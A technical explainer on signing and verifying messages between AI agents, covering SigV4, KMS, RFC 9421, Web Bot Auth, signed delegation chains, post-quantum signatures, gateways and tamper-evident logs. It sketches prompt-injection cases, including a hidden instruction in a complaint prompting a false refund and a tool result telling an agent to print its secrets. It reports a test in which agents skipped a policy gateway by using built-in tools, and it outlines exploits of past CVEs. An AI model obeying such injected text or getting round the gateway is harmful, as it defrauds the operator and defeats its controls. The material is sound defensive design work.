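A hostile agent could pass for a human by clearing the environment variables before it asks for credentials. Steele acknowledges this and presents the tool as an aid to operations, not as a barrier to attackers. The tool is useful for identifying which agent deleted a storage bucket by mistake.

### Messages that wait in a queue

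SigV4, like TLS, stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. When the planning agent puts a refund request into an Amazon SQS queue, SQS uses the signature to verify who sent the request, but doesn't pass the signature on to the payments agent.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* describes TLS with SigV4 or OAuth (the framework behind the JWT method above) as "typically sufficient" for direct calls within one trust zone, meaning a group of agents under one administration that share rules and keys. It recommends a separate signature on the message itself when the message passes through a queue or another intermediary, crosses into another trust zone or carries sensitive data. It rates the risk of leaving this out as high.

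It recommends a digital signature from AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which stores cryptographic keys and uses them on a customer's behalf.

1. The shop creates a pair of keys in KMS, one private and one public.
2. The planning agent sends its message to the KMS Sign operation and receives a signature.
3. It puts the message in the queue with the signature in an attached field.
4. The payments agent collects both and sends them to the KMS Verify operation. It acts on the message only if the signature is valid.

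The planning agent still uses SigV4 to sign its call to KMS, so the shop can let planning-role sign messages and let the payments agent's role only verify them. AWS suggests an alarm for any agent that starts signing when it should only verify.

The guidance offers proof of which specific agent sent a message, but its steps create only one key pair for each trust zone. As with a shared HMAC key, a valid signature then shows only that some agent in the zone signed the message. Separate keys for each agent would fix this but would mean more keys to manage. The steps also omit the timestamp and nonce that prevent replays, so the agents need to include both in the message before signing it.

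### GetCallerIdentity as proof of identity

A program that can't verify a SigV4 signature itself can have AWS verify it. STS, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials, has an operation called GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account and the role or user whose key signed the request.

1. The planning agent signs a GetCallerIdentity request but doesn't send it to AWS.
2. It gives the signed request to the payments agent.
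3. The payments agent forwards the request to STS.
4. STS checks the signature and replies with the name of planning-role.

The payments agent has learned the caller's role without seeing a secret key. The request has no nonce, like other SigV4 requests. The method depends on this because someone other than the signer has to be able to send the request.

A dishonest recipient can forward the signed GetCallerIdentity request to another verifier and pose as the planning agent until the request expires. The usual defence is an extra signed header that names the intended verifier. The signature covers only the GetCallerIdentity request, not the refund, so an attacker who can alter the rest of the exchange could attach it to a refund for a different amount. The planning agent could prevent this by putting a hash of the refund request in a signed header, as long as the payments agent checks the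 hash.

Two widely used programs adopted this method, and both made mistakes in checking the proof. HashiCorp Vault stores passwords and keys, and releases them to programs that prove who they are. In 2020, Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's security research team, described the first mistake (CVE-2020-16250) in *Enter the Vault*. Vault let the caller supply almost the whole request, including its headers and body, and sent it to STS without checking that it was a request for GetCallerIdentity.

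Wilhelm used a different STS operation, which exchanges a token from an outside login service for AWS credentials and includes the token's user name in its response. Anyone can set up a login service and issue a token with any user name, so Wilhelm used a complete, fake GetCallerIdentity response in XML as the name, with the role to impersonate inside it. He also added a header requesting the response in JSON, which left the XML in the name intact. Vault's XML parser skipped the surrounding JSON and read the fake response, which Vault accepted. An attacker could therefore log in to Vault as any AWS role that Vault trusted. HashiCorp's fix in August 2020 restricted the headers, required the GetCallerIdentity operation and checked the response more strictly.

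The second program, aws-iam-authenticator, lets people use AWS identities to log in to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines. The user signs a GetCallerIdentity request as a presigned URL and sends the URL as a login token. Gafnit Amiga of the security company Lightspin explained the program's flaw (CVE-2022-2385) in *Exploiting Authentication in AWS IAM Authenticator for Kubernetes* (2022).

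The authenticator ignored case in parameter names, but STS did not. An attacker could sign a URL with two versions of the same parameter, such as "X-Amz-Credential" with the attacker's access key ID and "x-amz-credential" with someone else's. STS used "X-Amz-Credential" to check the signature. The authenticator stored both under one lowercase name and kept whichever it processed last. The order was random, so the attack might take more than one try. On clusters that built user names from access key IDs, the attacker could take over another user's name and permissions. AWS said that other clusters were not affected, and that it had updated all clusters in its Kubernetes service by June 28, 2022.

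Neither attack broke SigV4. STS responded correctly each time, but the verifier had either let the caller choose what to request or read the caller's identity from text that STS interpreted differently. A safer verifier builds the request from a fixed template and takes from the caller only the values that must vary, such as the date, the credential field and the signature. It rejects duplicate names regardless of capitalization and takes the caller's identity only from a strictly parsed STS reply.

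### Tokens that other services can check

Since November 2025, AWS has offered a way to avoid forwarding requests. A program can exchange its AWS credentials for a short-lived JWT that AWS signs, then present the token to an external service (*Amazon IAM enables identity federation to external services using JSON Web Tokens*, 2025). The service checks the token with AWS's public key, so it needs neither the program's secret nor a call to STS for each login.

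A sample token from AWS contains the role, the account and the intended audience, "my-app", and is valid for 15 minutes. The audience field serves the same purpose as the extra header in a GetCallerIdentity request. A service with a different name should reject the token, even though the token's signature is valid.

The token still identifies only a role, and the outside service must accept AWS as an issuer. Many services accept only tokens from their own login systems. For these, AWS released a preview of IAM Credential Broker on November 29, 2026. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the broker stores the long-lived credentials for services such as Snowflake and Salesforce and gives the agent only a short-lived access token. When the agent acts for a user, it gets only that user's permissions.

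Large companies also run agents on other clouds and inside other vendors' software, each with its own controls. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says companies need to govern these agents as one environment, and doubts that the industry has fully solved that problem.

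## When do agents need public-key signatures instead of shared keys?

Suppose the courier that delivers the shop's parcels breaks a vase from order 92, and the shop's planning agent sends the courier's claims agent a request for $300. The two companies have never exchanged a secret key and use different clouds, so neither HMAC nor SigV4 is much help.

A digital signature works without a shared secret. The shop's planning agent signs the claim with its private key, and the courier's claims agent checks the signature with the matching public key, which the shop can safely post on its website. The courier still has to make sure that the key belongs to the shop.

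### Counting the keys

With shared keys, two agents need a secret that only they hold to prevent a third agent from forging their messages. A group of n agents that all message each other therefore needs n(n − 1)/2 secrets, whereas public-key signatures require only one key pair per agent.

| Agents | Pairwise secrets | Key pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

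If each pair of agents shares a secret key, adding an agent to a group of 100 means creating 100 new keys and delivering each one privately to two places. With public-key signatures, the new agent creates one key pair and publishes the public key. If an attacker breaks into one agent in a group of 100, the group must replace 99 shared keys but only one key pair if it uses signatures, although the other 99 agents must then learn that the old public key is no longer valid.

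Shared keys usually require fewer secrets than these numbers suggest, because few agents talk to all the others. An agent with ten partners needs only ten secrets. A central service can reduce this to one secret per agent, as AWS does with SigV4. But that service can forge any agent's messages, so the courier is unlikely to accept one run by the shop.

Signatures are also better for announcements because every recipient can verify the same signature. If the planning agent uses shared keys to send a new refund policy to 40 agents, it must either compute 40 tags with 40 secrets or use one secret that would let any of the 40 forge the next policy.

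### Settling a dispute

Suppose the courier pays $3,000 for the vase and the shop insists that it asked for $300. An HMAC tag can't settle the dispute, because either company could have computed it. If the $3,000 claim has a valid signature, only someone with the shop's private key could have signed it. The courier can give the signed claim and the shop's public key to an insurer, who can check the signature without learning any secret.

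*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the sender's signature protects the recipient. A malicious agent asks a harmless one to do something that turns out to be part of an attack. If the request was signed, the harmless agent can show who asked for it.

The shop could still argue that a thief had its key. Whoever signs a message chooses the time written in it, so a thief who steals the key in March can sign a claim dated February. It helps if someone else recorded when the claim arrived and when the shop reported the theft.

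The shop could also deny that the public key was ever its own. The courier may have downloaded the key from the shop's website, but a saved copy doesn't prove to an insurer where it came from. Companies that expect disputes over money should probably write their public keys into the contract.

### Signing a web request with RFC 9421

RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, is an Internet standard from February 2024 that provides a common format for signed web requests. Backman, Richer and Sporny designed it for cases where a proxy may change parts of a request on the way. The sender chooses which parts to sign, whereas in SigV4 they are largely fixed.

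The planning agent first hashes the body of its claim and puts the result in the Content-Digest header. It then follows the five steps in *HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer and Backman, 2021), a set of slides on an earlier draft.

1. Choose the covered components, meaning the parts of the request that the signature will protect, and the parameters, such as the time.
2. Put the value of each component into a standard form.
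3. Write them out, one per line, to make a text called the signature base.
4. Sign the signature base.
5. Add the signature and the parameters to the request as headers.

For the vase, the signature base could look like this, with words in parentheses in place of two long values:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": courier.example
"@path": /claims
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;nonce="(random value)";keyid="shop-key-3"
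```

Names that start with "@" refer to parts of the request that aren't ordinary headers, and "@authority" is the host. The last line lists the covered components and then the parameters: a creation time, an expiry time 300 seconds later, a nonce and a key identifier. These are all part of the text that the agent signed, so an attacker can't change any of them without invalidating the signature.

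The claims agent rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and checks the signature. It must also hash the body and compare the result with Content-Digest, as with the content hash in the shop's own envelopes. It also needs its own list of components that the signature on every claim must cover. A signature over the method alone is valid, but an attacker could move it to almost any other POST request.

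The standard also covers responses, which SigV4 leaves unprotected. It allows HMAC as well as digital signatures, and the IETF's test cases include a request signed with HMAC-SHA256. The shop could use one format everywhere, with shared keys between its own agents and key pairs for outsiders. A draft that Sheffer (2026) announced in April applies HTTP signatures to traffic between programs in different clouds, so requests stay protected when they pass through proxies and load balancers that end the TLS connection.

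### Web Bot Auth

RFC 9421 doesn't specify where the courier can find the shop's public key. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for finding keys on the open web, where an agent may visit thousands of sites that have never dealt with it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that each agent's provider publish its public keys at a web address, normally a fixed one on the provider's own domain. Each request includes a Signature-Agent header that points to the keys, and the signature covers this header. The receiving site fetches the keys and keeps a copy for later requests.

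Some protocols for web agents forbid HMAC because an agent can't agree on a secret with every website in advance, and because shared secrets make it hard to establish later who sent a given message.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Suppose a shopping assistant from assistant.example orders a vase from the shop. The shop can tell that the order came from a holder of assistant.example's key, but not whether the assistant's user wanted a vase. Meunier and Major leave user logins, authorization and delegation out of the protocol. They also point out that a valid signature doesn't mean the agent is benign. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

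The minimum signature is weak because it only has to cover the host (or the full address) and the Signature-Agent header, with a creation time, an expiry time and a key identifier. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. Until then, an attacker who sees one request with a minimal signature could reuse the signature to send any other request to the same site, including an order with a different body. Covering the method and path is optional, as is including a nonce. Content-Digest is also optional, because most automated requests have no body and hashing would force agents to hold large uploads in memory. The minimum may be good enough for recognising a search crawler, but a shop that takes orders should require the method, path, Content-Digest and a nonce.

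Web Bot Auth also gives the receiving site new ways to make mistakes. Suppose the site stores public keys by key identifier alone. An attacker publishes a key at evil.example and sends a request that gives that address, so the site saves the key. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but gives assistant.example as the address. The site finds the saved key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to assistant.example. To prevent this, the site has to look up each key by both address and identifier. It should also refuse to fetch keys from private network addresses, since the sender chooses the address and could point the site to its own internal servers.

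If a thief copies a private key, the provider can only remove the public key from its website and wait for each site to refresh its copy. In the draft's example, a site may keep a copy for a day.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and intends it to become a standard, but the version of September 1, 2026 is still a work in progress. That version lists software that implements it or earlier drafts, including Cloudflare's own, plugins for the Caddy and Apache web servers, and about a dozen clients. The list doesn't show how many websites check the signatures. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

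### What a signed Agent Card covers

An A2A agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a JSON file with its name, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Version 0.3 of the protocol, released in July 2025, added the option for the publisher to sign the card. The planning agent can then check that the claims agent's card is the one the courier published.

This helps when an attacker clones a real agent's card to attract its messages. Changing the address in the card invalidates the signature, while an unchanged copy has a valid signature but still directs messages to the courier. The attacker can then only remove the signature or sign a new card with another key, so the planning agent has to reject unsigned cards and know which key is the courier's.

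The signature on the card doesn't cover the messages agents send each other later, so someone could change the $300 claim in a queue without affecting the card. Version 0.3 of A2A relies on HTTPS and login credentials to protect messages, and the November 2025 version of MCP likewise defines no signature for individual messages. Avizeh and colleagues add that neither protocol enforces rules about what agents may do to each other. Two companies can fill part of this gap themselves by putting RFC 9421 signatures on the web requests that carry their A2A messages.

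A card could make this easier by listing the public key the agent uses for its messages. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft to Web Bot Auth, describes a card that includes an agent's keys, purpose and expected request rate. Its format differs from that of A2A's card, despite the similar name.

### Signed delegation chains

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), which Dalugoda published in April 2026, is meant to record a person's approval and what agents then did with it. For example, it could record that Maria, an employee of the shop, approved a $120 refund on order 81.

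1. The shop's server, called the issuer, creates a token with Maria's identifier, her request in plain words, the limits she declared and an empty list of hops. It signs these with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. Call this root signature R.
2. The planning agent passes the task to the payments agent. The first hop, h₁, records the planning agent's name, the time and a summary of how it understood the task. Its signature is σ₁ = Sign(R, h₁).
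3. The payments agent passes the task to a banking agent. The second hop has the signature σ₂ = Sign(R, h₁, σ₁, h₂).

Each signature covers everything before it. If someone edits h₁ afterwards, both σ₁ and σ₂ fail. An auditor needs only the issuer's 32-byte public key to check the whole chain and can do so years later without a network connection. Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten hops takes up 4 to 8 kilobytes and can be checked in less than two milliseconds.

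Dalugoda has since cut back what HDP is for. In the April paper, a verifier made seven checks, including whether the token had expired and whether it belonged to the current session, and agents were supposed to make these checks before acting. The draft of October 6, 2026, Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, keeps five checks:

- the version is correct
- the root signature is valid
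- the hops are in order, by number and by time
- every hop signature is valid
- the chain is no longer than the issuer allowed

The draft forbids services from granting or refusing a request because of a token, so HDP no longer helps the payments agent decide which requests to accept. If Maria's token is missing, an auditor should note it, but the payments agent must not refuse the refund for that reason. Dalugoda argues that a second access check alongside the system's own would give attackers another target.

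The hop signatures also don't prove that the agents took part, because the issuer makes all of them with its own key and the agents sign nothing. A valid σ₁ shows that the shop's server recorded a hop in the planning agent's name, but the planning agent may not have known about it. The courier would have little reason to accept such a chain as proof of what its own agent did. An agent also has to contact the issuer each time it adds a hop, so only the checking works offline.

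Dalugoda plans to let agents sign with their own keys, but only as an option. One reason is the history of OAuth. Version 1.0 made signing compulsory for clients, many programmers struggled to implement it correctly, and version 2.0 removed the rule.

The October draft corrects another claim in the April paper, that removing any hop would break the chain. If the payments agent deletes h₂ and σ₂, the remaining token is still valid but no longer records what the banking agent did. To detect this, someone else has to keep a hash of the complete token. An agent can also leave out a hop in the first place, so Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a tool gateway, record the hops.

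HDP remains one author's proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

### Quantum computers and the NSA's warning

Someone with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate a private key from its public key. This would break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods, including Ed25519 and the signatures in SigV4a. HMAC has no public key, so this attack doesn't apply to it. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack on HMAC, speeds up guessing, but finding a random 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

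On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, including taking inventory of public-key algorithms and signatures and buying systems whose algorithms can be replaced later. The agency called new discoveries by AI companies, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

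The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement on the same day that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the statement confirms discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, without identifying it. There is no public basis for concluding that the findings concern Ed25519, RSA or any other particular algorithm. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes a security executive who mentions a rumour that AI had cracked 2048-bit RSA, but officials have not said that anyone has broken current encryption.

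On November 30, Anthropic published a result about lattices, the mathematics behind both ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, and ML-KEM, its counterpart for agreeing on keys. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that the attack is far from practical, though Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at UC San Diego, warned that companies that stop migrating would be left with older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break.

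Official deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant algorithms vary. NIST's draft plan, as Avizeh and colleagues summarise it, deprecates RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) by 2030 and retires them by 2035. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their high-value assets. Britain's cybersecurity agency asks large organisations to finish moving by 2035.

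For the shop, the danger depends on how long a signature must be trusted. Someone with a quantum computer built in 2035 couldn't collect on a $300 claim that expired in 2026, but they could forge an HDP token dated 2026, and an auditor who relied on the signature alone couldn't tell it from a real one. HDP's current version accepts only Ed25519, so records that must last for decades need other evidence, such as hashes that an independent party stored at the time.

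If the shop sends an HMAC key to another company over an ordinary TLS connection, an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. If the companies still use the key at that point, the attacker can forge messages. The companies can avoid this by replacing keys regularly and sending new ones over connections that use post-quantum key exchange.

### Comparing the sizes

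NIST's deadlines apply to public-key algorithms, not to HMAC, so HMAC-SHA256 is largely unaffected. The NSA has a stricter list for national security systems, which doesn't apply to an online shop. The list's general-purpose algorithms are SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing and ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, for signatures (Stern, 2026). SHA-256 isn't among them, so a supplier to national security systems should expect to use HMAC with SHA-384 or SHA-512.

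Replacing Ed25519 with ML-DSA makes messages much larger. The ML-DSA sizes below come from FIPS 204, the NIST standard that defines it.

| Method | Tag or signature | Public key | Can an outsider check it without being able to forge? | Known quantum attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA256 | 32 bytes | None | No | Only faster guessing |
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | Yes | None that is practical |
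| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes | Yes | None that is practical |

At 200 messages a second, Ed25519 signatures add about 13 kilobytes a second and ML-DSA-87 signatures add about 925 kilobytes, which most networks can handle easily. Larger signatures are more of a problem in delegation chains. An HDP token with ten hops contains eleven signatures, which take up 704 bytes with Ed25519 and about 51 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87. HDP can carry the token in a web request's header, and many servers reject headers that large.

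RFC 9421 allows several signatures on one request, so a cautious company can sign with both an old and a new algorithm. The receiver has to require both signatures, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm.

### MAGIQ

Avizeh and colleagues designed MAGIQ, a post-quantum system for agents, partly to avoid the overhead of replacing every signature with a larger one. Agents communicate over a post-quantum version of TLS, and their owners limit which agents they may contact, how many sessions they may have, how many messages they may send in each, and for how long.

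MAGIQ enforces the message limit with a hash chain. Suppose the planning agent may send three messages to the claims agent.

1. The planning agent picks a random value s₀ and hashes it three times, which gives s₁, s₂ and s₃.
2. Its owner signs s₃, and the claims agent receives the signed value.
3. The first message includes s₂. The claims agent hashes it, gets s₃ and accepts.
4. The second message includes s₁ and the third s₀. The agent has nothing left to reveal for a fourth.

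Nobody can work out s₁ from s₂, because that would mean reversing the hash function. Each value is 32 bytes with SHA-256. The owner signs once per session instead of once per message. A revealed value doesn't depend on the message text, so on its own it can't show what the planning agent wrote. MAGIQ also links each message to a one-time signature or token, so the recipient can attribute the message to its sender.

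The building blocks include hash functions, HMAC and XMSS (a signature scheme based only on hashes). These don't rely on lattices, so new attacks on lattices wouldn't affect them, although the TLS connections may still use ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which do. Each XMSS private key consists of many one-time keys, and the signer must never use one of them twice. A program restored from a backup may have an outdated record of which ones it has already used. The NSA approves XMSS only for signing software and firmware.

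Avizeh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure, assuming that users and the authority that certifies their keys are trustworthy and that a central provider follows the protocol. They judge its overhead practical compared with SAGA, an earlier system that uses conventional public-key cryptography. MAGIQ's limits apply to the number of messages, not their content, so a compromised planning agent with three messages left can still send three false claims.

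## Who should hold the keys, and where should messages be checked?

An attacker who can get the planning agent to send a malicious request doesn't need its key. For example, if a hidden instruction in a customer's complaint leads the agent to request a $90 refund on an order that arrived intact, the code around the model signs that request like any other.

The key's location still matters because it determines whether an attacker can also copy the key and whether any component can reject a signing request.

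### Four places for a signing key

The simplest design keeps the key in the agent's own process. The model doesn't need to see the key, but its tools run in the same process. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists files, environment variables, logs and memory as places where an attacker who breaks into such a process looks for secrets. The attacker may not need to break in, since they can plant an instruction in a tool result for the model to print its environment variables, supposedly for debugging. Someone who copies the key can sign requests from their own computer, even after the shop has repaired the agent.

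A local proxy, like the one Jinno installed for Claude Code, is a separate program on the same machine that signs what the agent sends. If both run under the same user account, the agent can usually read the proxy's credentials. Running the proxy under its own account prevents this, but the proxy will still sign anything the agent sends unless it has rules about what to refuse.

A key management service such as AWS KMS never releases the key. An attacker who controls the planning agent can have KMS sign messages for as long as planning-role has permission, but the shop can withdraw that permission without replacing the key. AWS also suggests an alarm for sudden jumps in signing volume. KMS can compute HMAC tags as well as signatures, and it has separate permissions for making and checking them, so the payments agent could check a tag without being able to forge one. But KMS doesn't interpret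 the messages it signs, so its policies can restrict who signs but not how large a refund a message requests.

A signing gateway checks each request against a policy before signing it. In Ghosh's design, one service holds every agent's key and can run under another user account or on another machine. The model, its prompt, its tools' output and its planning code are outside the part of the system that must be trustworthy. If an administrator puts an agent's run on hold, the service stops signing for it.

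| Where the key is | Can an attacker who controls the agent steal it? | Can the attacker use it? | Can a policy refuse to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Yes | Yes, from anywhere | Not reliably, because the attacker controls the code that applies it |
| A local proxy | Yes, if the agent can read the proxy's files | Yes | Only if the proxy has such rules |
| A key management service | No | Yes, until the shop withdraws permission | Yes, based on the caller but not the meaning of the request |
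| A signing gateway | No | Only for requests that the policy allows | Yes |

With a $100 limit, the gateway would refuse a $1,200 refund but sign the false one for $90. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design that records the user's exact prompt before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't change this record later. A request must pass five layers of checks before it reaches the key, which is in dedicated hardware. If an employee had asked the planning agent only to summarise the day's complaints, comparing the $90 refund with that prompt could show that it was unwanted. The comparison would help much less if the employee had asked the agent to resolve the complaints.

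A break-in at a gateway can expose every agent. Someone who obtained the keys from Ghosh's service could sign messages as any agent, with any time and nonce, and grant permissions of any duration. The gateway could instead apply the policy and leave the keys in KMS or in hardware, where an intruder could misuse them but not steal them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* also recommends threshold signing, in which several machines each hold part of a key and must cooperate to sign.

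### How many keys, and what each leak exposes

AWS advises against one encryption key for all agents and recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone. Limiting the scope of each key reduces the damage if it leaks.

| Leaked HMAC key | What the thief can forge |
|---|---|
| One key for all agents | Any message between any of them |
| Key for one trust zone | Any message inside that zone |
| Key for one agent | Messages in that agent's name |
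| Master key from which the others come | Any message, including under keys that the shop has not issued yet |

Anyone who holds an HMAC key can forge messages with it, so per-agent keys suit a system where one trusted checker, such as a gateway, holds them all. Agents that check each other's messages directly need a separate key for each pair.

The gateway doesn't have to store a separate secret for each agent. It can keep one random master key and derive the rest with HMAC:

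planning agent's key = HMAC(master key, "agent-key, planning-agent, version 7")

The gateway sends the planning agent only this result, over a protected connection, and recomputes it whenever a message arrives. As in SigV4's key chain, the result doesn't reveal the key it was derived from, so the planning agent can't calculate the marketing agent's key.

*KVMARK* (2026) derives keys with a plain hash instead of HMAC. It detects tampering when agents pass each other a model's internal working data rather than text. Each agent's key is SHA-256(master key ‖ role name), which is vulnerable to length-extension attacks. An agent with the role "plan" could compute the key for a longer name that began with "plan" followed by SHA-256's padding bytes. HMAC would prevent this whatever the role names were. The weakness is harmless if role names come from a fixed list, since no sensible system would include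 such a name.

The master key must not also sign messages. If it did, an attacker could ask for a tag on the text "agent-key, planning-agent, version 7", and the tag would be the planning agent's key.

Receivers also have to limit what they accept from each key. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for passing security information between the parts of an agent system, checks three things: whether the signature is valid, whether this key may sign in this role, and whether the output is a permitted result of the input. Without the second check, a component that only converts messages between formats could use its valid key to sign the original request and every later step. With all three, someone who steals the memory component's key can sign that component's output but can't issue permissions or pose as another component. But someone who steals the key used to issue the original permissions can make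 those permissions as broad as they like, and the later checks won't narrow them.

### Replacing a key

Every key eventually needs replacing, and the planning agent and the payments agent can't switch at exactly the same moment. The key identifier in the envelope solves this. The shop can replace plan-pay-7 as follows:

1. Create plan-pay-8 and give it to the payments agent, which now accepts both keys.
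2. Give plan-pay-8 to the planning agent, which starts signing with it.
3. Keep accepting plan-pay-7 until the last message signed with it has arrived or expired.
4. Delete plan-pay-7.

If the first two steps were reversed, the payments agent would reject valid requests because it wouldn't have the new key yet. The length of the overlap in step 3 depends on the slowest route. Messages valid for five minutes need an overlap of about ten minutes to allow for a fast clock, but a queue that holds requests for three days needs slightly more than three days.

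AWS recommends automatic key rotation in KMS, but KMS has long offered it only for symmetric encryption keys. A team that signs with KMS should therefore check whether it has to replace its signing keys itself.

After a key is stolen, there should be no period when both the old and new keys work. The payments agent must stop accepting plan-pay-7 immediately. Some legitimate requests in the queue will fail, and the planning agent will have to sign them again. Accepting only messages dated before the theft wouldn't work, because the thief can backdate messages. Notes in long-term memory are harder to handle because it may be impossible to recreate them. The shop can keep those whose hashes it had already recorded somewhere the thief couldn't edit.

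A revoked key still works with each receiver until that receiver updates its list of keys. If the payments agent refreshes its list every hour, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to an hour after it is revoked. Short-lived keys help when nobody notices the theft, because they expire without being revoked.

### Before the model reads and before a tool runs

A message to an agent can cause harm in two steps: the model reads it, and then the software runs a tool call the model produced. Each step needs its own check.

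| Event | Check before text enters the context | Check before the tool call runs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without a key puts a forged approval in the queue | Rejects it | Catches only a call that breaks the policy |
| Someone copies last week's refund request back into the queue | Rejects it | May allow a second refund |
| A customer's genuine complaint contains a hidden instruction | Lets it through | Catches only a call that breaks the policy |
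| The model misreads $120 as $1,200 | Has nothing to catch | Refuses the call if the limit is $100 |

The first check has to happen each time an agent reads a stored message, not only when another agent writes it, because someone could edit the message in between. It also can't cover most web pages and customers' emails, which the agent has to read even though they have no signature the shop can verify.

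Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, links the two checks. When a user's signed message passes the first, the gateway records that person as the session's active user. Each tool call must then include the identifier of the latest verified message, which expires after a set time. The gateway applies the active user's permissions to the call, so adding "the owner approved this" to the context doesn't change those permissions. It checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable, and finally whether the tool has reached its rate limit. Refused calls don't count toward that limit, so an attacker can't use it up with bad requests.

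The second check still permits a harmful series of calls if each call is acceptable on its own. Ten false refunds of $90 would each pass a $100 limit, although a limit on the daily total would stop some of them.

Both checks belong outside the model. If the software writes "signature valid" above a message and lets the model decide what to do, an attacker can write the same words inside a forged message. The rules also need protection from the agent's tools. A model with a file tool could edit a policy file on the agent's own machine, so Kodathala keeps the policy on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Similarly, the model in Maloyan's AttestMCP has no operation for adding entries to the table of permitted calls.

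The software has to refuse a request when a check fails or can't run, just as it does when the nonce store is unreachable. Otherwise, an attacker could get a forged request accepted by overloading the gateway. Kodathala's default policy also refuses calls to any tool it doesn't list, and the gateway reports each refusal as a protocol error so the agent's software can't mistake it for the tool's result. Because of this strictness, the shop can't issue refunds while its only gateway is down.

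A gateway is useless if the agent can bypass it. Kodathala tested two agent programs with the gateway connected but their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if it finds overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. The strongest keeps passwords and API keys on the gateway. The agent refers to each secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has approved the call. A built-in tool might still run, but it would have no credentials for sending money.

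### Audit logs that reveal edits

The shop also needs a record of what the gateway accepted and refused, and an attacker who gets in will want to edit it. aiAuthZ stores with each entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ entryₙ)

Changing entry 40 from "refused" to "allowed" changes h₄₀, so it no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. A program that recomputes the chain can report where the first break is and whether a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry caused it.

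The formula contains no secret, so someone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 40, recompute every later hash and leave a chain with no breaks. Someone who deletes the last five entries doesn't have to recompute anything. Replacing the hash with HMAC would stop a database administrator who lacked the key, but not an attacker who had taken over the gateway and its key.

The shop can fix this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place that the gateway can't change, such as storage that forbids edits or a public log. If it does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection. Ghosh similarly relies on outside witnesses, because a thief with the signing keys could sign a summary of invented records.

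Privacy law may require the shop to erase a customer's messages, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can edit. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the messages and computes the chain over their hashes, so it can delete the encrypted text without breaking the chain. Anyone who has the remaining hash could still recover a short, predictable message by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results with it. Ghosh adds a random value, called a salt, to such data before hashing it and gives the salt only to the agent concerned.

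### Adding signatures to a running system

*Trust No Sender* (Bob, 2026) gives a small example from May 2026. Bob is a group of AI sessions that work on software in parallel, and one of them wrote the account. To avoid duplicating work, each session claims a task in a shared database before starting it. The name on a claim was free text, so any session could claim a task under another's name.

Bob added an HMAC tag to each claim, using a separate secret for each agent. The tag covers the session's name, the task, the epoch number and the expiry time, and whoever reads the claim recomputes it. He protected messages between sessions the same way. The module is about 60 lines long, and Bob wrote 18 tests for it, including ones for altered tags and unknown agents.

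Each agent's secret is in its own file, but all the files are in one directory, so a session that can read every file there can sign as any other agent. The code separates the fields with vertical bars, but the session's name is free text and could contain one.

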